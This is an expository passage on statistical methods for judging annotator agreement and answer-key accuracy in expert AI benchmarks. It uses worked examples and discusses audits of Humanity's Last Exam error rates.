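D_o is the average distance between labels different people gave the same item. D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For categories such as A, B, C and D, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical ratings, it can be the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 are 1 apart, and ratings of 1 and 5 are 16 apart. If eight specialists each review only the questions in their own field, alpha can still use every question with at least two labels.

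| Statistic | Number of raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two at a time | Leaves out incomplete pairs | No credit for near misses |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Needs both labels | Only in its weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Needs equal numbers of labels per item | No credit for near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Allows them | Yes, with a suitable distance |

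Adding raters or switching to alpha doesn't remove the effect of lopsided categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that this effect occurs in all kappa-like measures. For the table of 100 keys, alpha is also about −0.05.

### How wide the uncertainty is

James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement figure. Suppose two validators answer each of 300 four-option questions and match the key 65% of the time. If all 600 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 69%. But two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, since bad wording can mislead both validators. If the second validator added no information at all, the interval would widen to 60–70%, or 0.46 to 0.61 after correcting for guessing.

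Kappa is much more uncertain when reviewers judge whether the answer key is correct. Suppose two reviewers each reject the key's answer to 15 of 300 questions, and 5 of those questions are the same. Their kappa is 0.30, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.52. The interval is wide because kappa depends mainly on the 25 questions where at least one reviewer rejected the key's answer.

Estimates of the error rate of answer keys have the same problem. Recchia and colleagues counted 7 unreliable questions among GPQA Diamond's 198, or 3.5%. If those 198 are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar questions, the 95% interval is about 2% to 7%. This interval accounts for sampling variation but not for errors that the reviewers missed.

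### More questions or more raters

A project with a fixed budget can pay for more questions or for more people per question. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared these options using simulations. The simulator generated labels for a group of human raters and for two AI models. Model A's labels followed the same distribution as the humans', and model B's had added errors. The researchers then checked whether a statistical test could detect that model A was better, varying the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

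The simulations imitated five sets of real labels. Three cover toxic comments (Toxicity), unsafe chatbot conversations (DICES) and offensive text (D3code), and the other two cover tweets about jobs. For one level of added error, the table gives the smallest budget at which the simulations detected the difference and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Scored by accuracy | Scored by total variation |
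|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| D3code | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

Accuracy here means how often a model's most common label matches the humans'. Total variation compares the full spread of labels, so a 6–4 split among ten people counts differently from a 10–0 split.

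For accuracy, using one or two raters and many items usually worked best. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, model A came out ahead 86% of the time with one rater for each of 2,500 items, but only 23% of the time with 250 raters for each of 10 items. Pandita and colleagues explain that a majority vote over many labels hides model B's errors, and that results vary more with fewer items.

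In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google blog post about the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. This advice is for projects meant to capture the range of human opinion. Even in those projects, 1,000 labels at 120 raters per item cover only about eight comments, too few to represent much of what people write online.

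A benchmark like GPQA scores models by accuracy against a single answer, so the study's results favour more questions. But they don't show that a second validator is a waste of money, because the simulation assumes the most common human label is correct. The main reason to pay a second validator is to find out whether the keyed answer is wrong.

Other studies seem to conflict, but they used different scoring methods and different numbers of raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. With total variation, Pandita and colleagues found that more raters per item generally helped at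 a fixed budget. At their lowest level of added error, however, moving from one rater towards ten made the test less sensitive, and only further raters helped. When two systems are close in quality, one rating per item could therefore work better than two, but that result would not show how well 100 would work.

These simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person, but in practice one strict rater may label hundreds of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real raters along with their habits. On the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Expert benchmarks probably have the same problem, because a few specialists often check many questions each.

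### Asking the same person twice

The statistics so far compare people with each other or with an answer key. Intra-annotator agreement is how often one person gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. If people often contradict themselves, some of the disagreement between them may not come from differences in knowledge or opinion.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) tested whether people give the same labels twice, using 50 items from each of four language tasks, such as judging whether a text is offensive or whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had only two or three possible labels. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. They probably changed their labels more often than they would have on ordinary items, because the researchers had chosen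 items on which earlier labellers disagreed.

The study also proposed using the two measures together to diagnose disagreement. If people disagree with each other but are consistent over time, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was careless. This is plausible, but the study's own test didn't support it. Two postdoctoral researchers classified the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their categories didn't explain the agreement rates, and they often disagreed about how to classify an item. Repeat labelling can therefore measure how stable the answers are, but it is weak evidence about why people disagree.

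Repeat checks are harder to arrange for expert questions. A validator who spent half an hour on a physics problem may remember the answer weeks later, so the two attempts would have to be far apart, and the second would have to come before the validator sees the answer key.

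## What agreement shows about correctness

Statistics such as kappa and alpha measure how consistently people label. Estimating the probability that a keyed answer is right requires Bayes' rule, which combines how likely the key was to be right before anyone checked it with how likely the validators' answers would be if the key were right and if it were wrong.

### How far two validators can shift the odds

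Suppose the keyed answer to a four-option question is 90% likely to be right before validation, or odds of 9 to 1. Each validator works blind and chooses the right answer with probability a. Validators who get it wrong are equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the question author's. A validator confirms the key by choosing the keyed option and rejects it by choosing any other.

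If the key is right, a validator confirms it with probability a. If it is wrong, a validator confirms it only by making a mistake that happens to land on the keyed option, which has probability (1 − a)/3. Each validator therefore multiplies the odds that the key is right by one of these factors:

- confirmation: a / [(1 − a)/3]
- rejection: (1 − a) / [1 − (1 − a)/3]

When validators are right 65% of the time, each confirmation multiplies the odds that the key is right by 5.57, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.40. Two confirmations raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 279 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Two rejections lower them to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%. The table gives the corresponding probabilities for stronger and weaker validators.

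| Validators' accuracy | Both confirm | One confirms, one rejects | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 96% | 9% |
| 65% | 99.6% | 95% | 59% |
| 40% | 97% | 93% | 84% |

Two rejections almost certainly mean the answer key is wrong if the validators are 90% accurate, but if they are 40% accurate, two rejections lower the probability that the key is right only from 90% to 84%. Validators this weak also reject most questions with correct keys, so their rejections do little to distinguish a hard question from a wrong key. Eight rejections in a row would make the key more likely wrong than right, compared with three from validators who are 65% accurate.

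The answers that the rejecting validators chose also matter. If two validators who are each 65% accurate reject the key and pick different options, the key is still 69% likely to be right. If they pick the same option, the probability drops to 45%, because independent mistakes seldom coincide. A project that records only "confirmed" or "rejected" loses this information.

Agreement between the validators can be low even when most keys are correct. Two validators who are each 65% accurate agree only about 46% of the time, as calculated earlier, and two who are each 40% accurate agree only 28% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Low agreement on a difficult benchmark is therefore a better measure of how hard the questions are for the validators than of the key error rate.

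These probabilities determine how many right and wrong keys survive a rule for keeping questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 of them with right keys, two validators with 65% accuracy both confirm about 380 of the right keys and one of the 100 wrong ones. A project that keeps only those questions has an almost perfect answer key, but it discards 520 questions with right keys, and in practice these would tend to be the hard ones. If it keeps every question with at least one confirmation, it retains 790 questions with right keys and 22 with wrong keys, for a key error rate of 2.7%.

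Accuracy here means how often experts find the true answer, whereas GPQA's 65% is how often they matched the answer key. If 10% of the keyed answers had been wrong, experts who matched 65% of them would have been correct on about 71% of the questions, because every correct answer to a miskeyed question would have been marked wrong.

### Mistakes that experts share

The 99.6% depends mainly on the assumption that a validator who makes a mistake is unlikely to make the author's mistake. Suppose instead that whenever the key is wrong, each validator has a 50% chance of making the same error as the author. This could happen if the error comes from a standard textbook or an approximation that everyone in the field uses. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds that the key is correct by only 1.3 (0.65/0.5) instead of 5.57. After two confirmations, the key is about 94% likely to be correct, so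 the chance that it is wrong is about 6% rather than 0.4%.

That calculation still allows for one validator falling for the error when the other doesn't. If either both fall for it or neither does, perhaps because they had the same supervisor, the key has an 88% chance of being correct after two confirmations, slightly less than before anyone checked it. The chance drops because, in this case, both validators confirm a wrong key half the time but a right one only 42% of the time.

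Experts' mistakes can also be correlated without a shared misconception, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose validators are 90% accurate on half the questions and 40% accurate on the rest, so their average is still 65%. After two rejections, the key is now 68% likely to be right instead of 59%. The first rejection is partly a sign that the question is hard, which makes the second less surprising.

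Even sound background knowledge can mislead a whole panel. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every professional knew that expensive works are rare and reasonably leaned towards a low price, so a majority vote counted that one piece of knowledge again for each person on the panel.

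Prelec and colleagues also simulated questions with two possible answers, using ideally rational voters who each held one piece of evidence. Individual voters were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. A majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, while one of 55% was little better than a coin toss. Adding voters didn't remove these errors, because on some questions the available evidence leads most voters to the wrong answer.

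### How filtering against AI models collects wrong keys

All the probabilities so far start from a 90% chance that the key is right. Adversarial filtering lowers that starting point before any validator sees the question.

A well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that contributors had to test each question on several leading AI models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

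A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the filter keeps both. Suppose authors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models match a wrong key 5% of the time. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and about 47.5 with wrong keys, so 20% of what remains is wrong. If they solve 95%, it keeps 47.5 of each, and half the remaining keys are wrong. In general:

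share of wrong keys = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

Here e is the key error rate before filtering, m is how often models match a wrong key, and s is how often they solve a sound question. As s approaches 100%, almost all the remaining questions have wrong keys. The proportion of wrong keys rises even when authors are just as careful, because better models leave fewer sound questions to dilute the same number of mistakes. Phan and colleagues filtered with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1. Filtering with the much stronger models of 2026 would make the problem considerably worse.

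If the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam had all been different questions, and 5% had wrong answer keys that models seldom matched, about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions that passed the model screening, or roughly a quarter, would have had wrong keys. The true starting error rate is unknown, and some attempts were probably revised versions of earlier ones. Human reviewers later rejected many of the remaining questions, though the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

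Validators have a harder job after such a filter. If half the remaining keys are wrong, a key confirmed by two independent validators who are each 65% accurate has a 97% chance of being correct, instead of 99.6%. Questions that strong models get wrong are also often hard for people. If the validators are only 40% accurate, a key they both confirm has just an 80% chance of being correct.

Models learn from much the same textbooks and papers as people, so they may often repeat an author's mistake when it is a common one. The filter then discards the question because the models appear to have solved it, which partly offsets the rise in the share of wrong keys. If models matched half of the wrong keys instead of 5%, that share would be about 12% instead of 20% in the 80% case. The mistakes that survive would tend to be unusual ones, which an independent expert is less likely to repeat.

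The filter also lets through some questions that models answered correctly, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer. Phan and colleagues therefore told reviewers to check that a model really had answered wrongly.

Comparing models of different strength filters questions better than requiring them all to fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) selects training questions this way, keeping those that a strong model solved at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one. It notes that when the weak model does better, the answer key often contains an incorrect but plausible answer. A strong model's success is some evidence that the key is right, but the report also keeps any question that the weak model never solved. As worded, that rule admits questions on which neither model ever matches the key, and those are especially likely to have wrong keys.

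### The author's advantage

Many question authors never had to solve their own questions, because they started from something they knew and worked backwards. Letting the majority decide when validators reject an answer key overlooks this and treats the author as one more solver.

For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the larger factor of the product. The author is almost certain to be right, while a mathematician without a computer might not find the answer in a week. Similarly, an author can differentiate a complicated function, which is routine, and ask others to integrate the result, which may be very hard. In laboratory science, the author may have watched the experiment. Authors also choose the topic and can spend days on it, while a validator may work in a different specialty and have only 15 minutes.

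Suppose two independent validators, who are each right 65% of the time, choose the same option and the author chose another. If authors are right 90% of the time, the validators' option is slightly more likely to be correct than the author's, by 52% to 45%. If authors are right 95% of the time, the author's answer is more likely to be correct, by 63% to 34%, so settling such disagreements by majority vote would make the answer key worse.

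Humanity's Last Exam includes questions based on its contributors' own experiments because Phan and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that isn't indexed on the internet. They acknowledge that outside reviewers often find this knowledge difficult to verify. If validators can only guess the result of an unpublished experiment, both factors in the formula equal 1, and their answers don't change the odds. The answer key is then as reliable as the question's author, however many experts review it.

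Competent validators reject an answer key both when its author is wrong and when its author knows something they don't, so distinguishing the two cases depends on the evidence the author can supply. If the answer is the prime factors of a large number, anyone can check it by multiplying them, so it doesn't matter that the validators couldn't find them. For a laboratory result, the author needs to supply at least the data and the method, and a single unreplicated measurement may be wrong even if the author reports it honestly.

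An author who alters a known result also loses some of the advantage. If the author changes a condition so that models can no longer find the answer online, or keeps changing it until they start to fail, the author may have to derive the new answer like everybody else.

A single reviewer can also know something that the others have missed. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled whether an answer was valid. A majority vote would have discarded the best evidence the panel had. Statisticians have developed methods that give some people's answers more weight, even when there is no trusted answer key to show who deserves it.

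### Estimating accuracy without a key

Several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient, and nobody knows the true one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows that each clinician's error rates can still be estimated from the pattern of agreement across many patients.

A simplified case shows why this is possible. Three reviewers judge many statements as true or false, their mistakes are independent, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. If reviewers 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and agree on a share A₁₂ of statements, then:

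2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each pair of reviewers gives one such equation, so three reviewers give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of statements, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Solving the equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Two reviewers give only one equation for two unknowns, which is why *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers. Kappa between two fallible observers can't show how often either is wrong.

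The full method gives each person a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported label. It starts, usually from the majority answers, and then alternates between two calculations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both.

1. Estimate the true labels. For item i, the probability P_i(k) that the true label is k is proportional to π_k × Π_m θ_m(z_im | k). Here π_k is how common label k is, z_im is the label that person m gave, and θ_m(j | k) is how often person m reports j when the truth is k.
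2. Re-estimate the error rates. θ_m(j | k) becomes the sum of P_i(k) over the items that person m labelled j, divided by the sum over all items that this person labelled. π_k becomes the average of P_i(k) over all items.

These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose the current estimates are that half of a set of disputed keys are valid, one reviewer is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the strong reviewer calls a key invalid and the other two call it valid, the probability that it is valid is 20%. In the next round, the strong reviewer gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on that key, and the other two get 0.2 each.

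The numbers the method settles on may not be the best ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, note that the function being maximised is not convex, so it can have several peaks, which makes the method's performance hard to justify in theory. The equations above also have a mirror-image solution in which the three reviewers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Choosing between the solutions requires assuming that people are generally better than chance, an assumption that is least safe on trick questions.

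Dawid and Skene's method also suits expert benchmarks poorly for more practical reasons. It needs the same people to label many of the same items, but a benchmark may have two validators per question, drawn from a large pool. A table of how often someone reports B when the truth is C is also meaningless for multiple-choice questions, because the answer that B stands for changes with each question. A project would instead have to estimate a single accuracy per person, or apply the method to verdicts of "valid" and "invalid".

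Giving each person a single accuracy ignores how much questions differ in difficulty. An extension called GLAD gives each person an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds parameters for how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. The paper describes the model as inferring "consensus categories", which is accurate because even a better model of how people label items uses only their labels as evidence.

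### What shared errors do to these estimates

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, but reviewers 1 and 2 trained together and always give the same verdict, while reviewer 3 judges independently. Reviewers 1 and 2 then each agree with reviewer 3 on 58% of statements. The equations above give accuracies of 100% for reviewers 1 and 2 and 58% for reviewer 3. Reviewers 1 and 2 get perfect estimates because of their shared background, and the method will overrule reviewer 3 whenever they disagree.

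Medical statisticians have long known about the problem. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how such estimates behave when the errors of tests or observers are related. The problem is more pressing now that AI models often do the judging, because many of them learn from the same data.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a larger panel doesn't necessarily help. In one case, every judge is better than chance, but on some items the whole panel shifts together to the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence for that answer, and its error rate never falls to zero, no matter how many judges are added. In another case, each judge's vote is uninformative by itself, and the only clue to the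 true label is how closely the judges agree.

Their remedy is to model how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and let that tendency depend on the true label. It improved on the older methods in tests with six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality. But six judges already form 15 pairs, and estimating each pair's tendency takes many items that both have judged. Human specialists on a panel rarely judge that many of the same items.

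If judges' errors may be related in any way, we can't tell from the labels alone how many keys are right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for AI judges giving yes-or-no answers, and the same argument applies to people. Any pattern of approvals could arise if judges approved right and wrong keys in exactly the same way. The same data would then fit a benchmark with no wrong keys, only wrong keys, or anything in between. Assuming that judges are at least as likely to approve a right key as a wrong one doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

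Separate evidence of the reviewers' accuracy narrows the range. Suppose reviewers approve a fraction w of all keys, and a separate test shows that they approve at least a fraction a of right keys and reject at least a fraction b of wrong ones. Then the fraction of keys that are right lies between (w + b − 1)/b and w/a. For example, if reviewers approve 85% of all keys, at least 95% of right ones, and reject at least 60% of wrong ones, then between 75% and 89% of the keys are right. These bounds hold no matter how strongly the reviewers' mistakes are correlated.

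A benchmark team could estimate b by mixing some questions with deliberately wrong answer keys into the reviewers' work. The estimate would be accurate only if the planted errors resembled real ones, and they are likely to be easier to spot than errors that an expert sincerely believes. Recording which reviewer approved which answer also helps. In an application to toxic comments, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer roughly halved the width of the range by using each named model's answers and measured accuracy instead of a count of votes.

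### When the majority is wrong: the surprisingly popular answer

The "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec and colleagues can work on a single question, without a record of past answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it comes second in the count.

Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

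In an idealised version, two thirds of people (67%) vote yes. The yes voters predict that 86% will vote yes, and the no voters predict 71%, which averages to 81% across all voters. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

Confidence can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with the same votes and confidence levels. Respondents predict, on average, that 42% of people will answer "yes", which makes "yes" surprisingly popular, and it is correct. A method that uses only votes and confidence would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

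For two options, Prelec and colleagues prove that people will on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everybody votes for it. The proof assumes a very large group of ideally rational people who know how the votes would split under each possible answer but don't know which answer is true. With more than two options, several answers can beat their predictions, so the rule gives each option k this score:

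score of k = share voting for k × Σ_i (votes for i predicted by k's voters / votes for k predicted by i's voters)

An answer scores well if its supporters expect many votes for its rivals and the rivals' supporters expect few votes for it. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores 2.0 and "yes" scores 0.8. With several options, the guarantee also requires that people who vote for an answer believe in it more strongly than other voters do.

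Across 490 two-way questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority. In the test closest to an expert benchmark, 25 dermatologists judged whether photographed skin lesions were malignant, and the rule agreed with the correct diagnoses from biopsies better than a majority vote did. On the art prices, the rule classified a work as expensive once about 25% of the panel did, instead of 50%, which removed the bias towards low prices.

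The rule is best suited to questions where a few people have decisive evidence and know that few others have it. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes this as evidence "concentrated in small groups". The reviewer who remembers a decades-old paper is an example, since they would expect most colleagues to get the answer wrong.

On many expert questions, such as an original physics derivation, nobody knows how colleagues will answer, and a validator who drops a minus sign has no reason to expect disagreement. If predictions of colleagues' answers are close to even, the rule gives much the same result as a majority vote. If no one on the panel has the decisive evidence, as with the aether in 1880, the rule can only return the answer that best fits what the panel knows.

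Small panels are a more practical obstacle. Suppose three validators review a key. Two approve it and predict that 90% of experts would approve it, while the third rejects it and predicts 60% approval. Predicted approval averages 80% and actual approval is 67%, so the rule selects the third validator's answer. It would do so whether that validator had remembered a crucial paper or made a mistake. The smallest groups in the simulations had six people, and the real experiments used between a dozen and about fifty per question, far more specialists than most benchmark developers can afford to hire for each item.

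## Why audits of Humanity's Last Exam count different error rates

Three audits of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reached different results. The exam's makers estimate that experts reject 15.4% of the answers. One outside group estimates 29% for chemistry and biology, and another accepted only 27% of all the questions without changes. Much of the difference comes from which questions each group checked and what it counted as an error.

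### How the makers chose the questions

Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to supply a precise question, a short answer and a detailed explanation. But to earn any reward, a question first had to stump the AI models, so contributors had good reason to look for whatever models got wrong, including trick wording.

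Human review narrowed the roughly 13,000 questions that the models had failed to answer correctly to about 6,000 candidates and then to the final set, with some questions held back as a private test. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the author improve it. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions.

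Reviewers could skip any check that would take more than five minutes. A question could therefore enter the benchmark after one review and an organiser's approval, even if only its author had worked out the answer.

The makers later invited the public to report errors and removed questions that a model could easily answer with a search engine. Phan and colleagues describe an earlier version with 3,000 questions, and the current one has 2,500.

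### The audits and their rules

The benchmark's makers published one estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark and another for biology, chemistry and health. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI systems for searching scientific papers, released an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes FutureHouse's method as human review combined with AI-backed analysis. In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked every question.

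| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, whole benchmark | 200 or 300, all subjects | An error on which auditors, organisers and author agreed | 15.4% |
| Makers, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection that survived review by several experts and the author's rebuttal | about 18% |
| Same review, stricter rule | Same | One dissenting expert | 25% |
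| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Direct conflict with peer-reviewed literature | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A flaw in the question, answer or explanation, or too little evidence to decide | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

To estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark, the makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed each suspected error until they all agreed. The first round showed which kinds of question tended to be wrong, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from authors with low acceptance rates. The makers removed or revised similar questions, then drew a new sample and estimated an error rate of 15.4%.

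The makers' 2025 preprint gives a sample size of 300 questions per round, but the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives 200. Neither size produces exactly 15.4%, since 31 of 200 is 15.5% and 46 of 300 is 15.3%, so the makers must have left some questions out of the count or adjusted the result. The 95% interval is about 11% to 21% with 200 questions and 12% to 20% with 300.

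Zhai and colleagues worked in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question to help identify answers that might be wrong. Alibaba's own experts then reviewed the results and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed corrections to questions that looked faulty but repairable, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 that the experts could neither accept nor repair.

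### One dissenter or an agreed verdict

The makers' targeted review allows the cleanest comparison of decision rules, because the same experts looked at the same questions. The error rate is 25% if every question with at least one dissenter counts, but 18% if only those where an objection remained after discussion count. The discussion therefore cleared more than a quarter of the disputed questions.

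A one-dissenter rule produces a higher figure as more people review each question, even if the questions don't change. Suppose 150 of 1,000 keyed answers are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If three reviewers judge each question independently, the results depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Reported rate |
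|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three rejects | 140 | 121 | 26% |
| At least two of three reject | 97 | 6 | 10% |
| All three reject | 32 | 0 | 3% |

The true error rate is 15% in every row. The one-dissenter rule finds nearly all the wrong answers, but almost half of the questions it rejects have correct answers. A majority rule rejects few questions with correct answers but misses a third of the errors.

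Audits with AI reviewers also count fewer errors when more reviewers must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for mistakes in a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. One AI model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

A reasonable procedure is to let one dissenter reopen a question and then have experts settle it on the evidence. In the example above, if experts judged every disputed question correctly, they would uphold all 140 detected errors, clear the 121 sound questions and report an error rate of 14%. The makers' procedure is similar, and it protects questions that only one reviewer knows enough to confirm.

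Real adjudication is imperfect, and the author's part in it tends to lower the error count. The author knows the argument for the answer key better than anyone else and has little reason to concede when a prize or co-authorship is at stake. If authors talked reviewers out of a fifth of their correct objections, the example's 14% would fall to about 11%. Adjudication also covers only disputed questions, so it never adds errors that every reviewer missed. The makers' 18% could therefore be too low, even though 25% is too high for the same questions.

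### Different subjects and fallible reviewers

The 15.4% error rate and FutureHouse's 29% can both be right, because the first is for the whole benchmark and the second is for biology, medicine and chemistry. Biology and medicine make up 11% of HLE and chemistry 7%, while mathematics makes up 41%. If 29% of the answers in those three subjects were wrong, an error rate of about 12% in the other subjects would bring the total to 15.4%. A lower rate there is plausible because mathematicians can often prove a colleague wrong, while biologists may have to weigh several conflicting papers.

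The makers note that disagreement is common in medicine and that their rates are similar to those of other well-known benchmarks. But similar rates elsewhere don't make the affected questions any better, and questions on topics where physicians often disagree need particular care before anyone marks a model against a single answer.

The measured error rate also depends on the reviewers' skill. Fully solving a question is more demanding than reviewing it for five minutes, but some HLE questions concern narrow specialties that few students know. Students may accept a wrong answer because they miss the error, or reject a right one because they made a mistake themselves.

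*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for fallible human checkers of AI answers, and it applies equally to answer keys. If reviewers approve a share r of all answers, a share s of the right ones and a share α of the wrong ones, then the true share of right answers is:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

A disagreement rate of 15.4% means that the agreement rate, r, is 84.6%. If the reviewers approved 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 20% of HLE's answers would be wrong. If they approved 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about 7% would be wrong. The higher figure is more likely because adjudication presumably removed many of the students' mistakes, but we can't tell how much more likely without measuring the two approval rates, s and α.

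### What counts as an error

FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published literature, which is not quite the same as counting wrong answers. One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The benchmark's answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

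The author could reply that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but a chemist could reasonably exclude it and name another gas. The question therefore counts towards the key error rate, although the author hasn't made a straightforward factual mistake.

Zhai and colleagues used a broader definition of error that includes flaws in the explanation, so not all of their 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score under standard scoring.

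Their results make it possible to estimate how many revisions could affect scores. Zhai and colleagues tested models on all the text-only questions and separately on those where the wording or the answer had changed. Only the changed questions can move the overall score, so:

gain on all questions = share changed × gain on changed questions

GPT-5.2, for example, gained 9.95 points on all questions and 38.04 points on the changed ones, which implies that about 26% of the text-only questions changed. The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. If a similar share of the questions with images changed, the revisers changed the wording or answer of about 650 questions and only the explanation of roughly 490.

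Even the 650 are not all wrong answers. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question wording concerned notation, terminology or formatting that obscured the meaning. In biology and medicine, 97% of the faults in answers were plainly incorrect answers. For example, one question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain.

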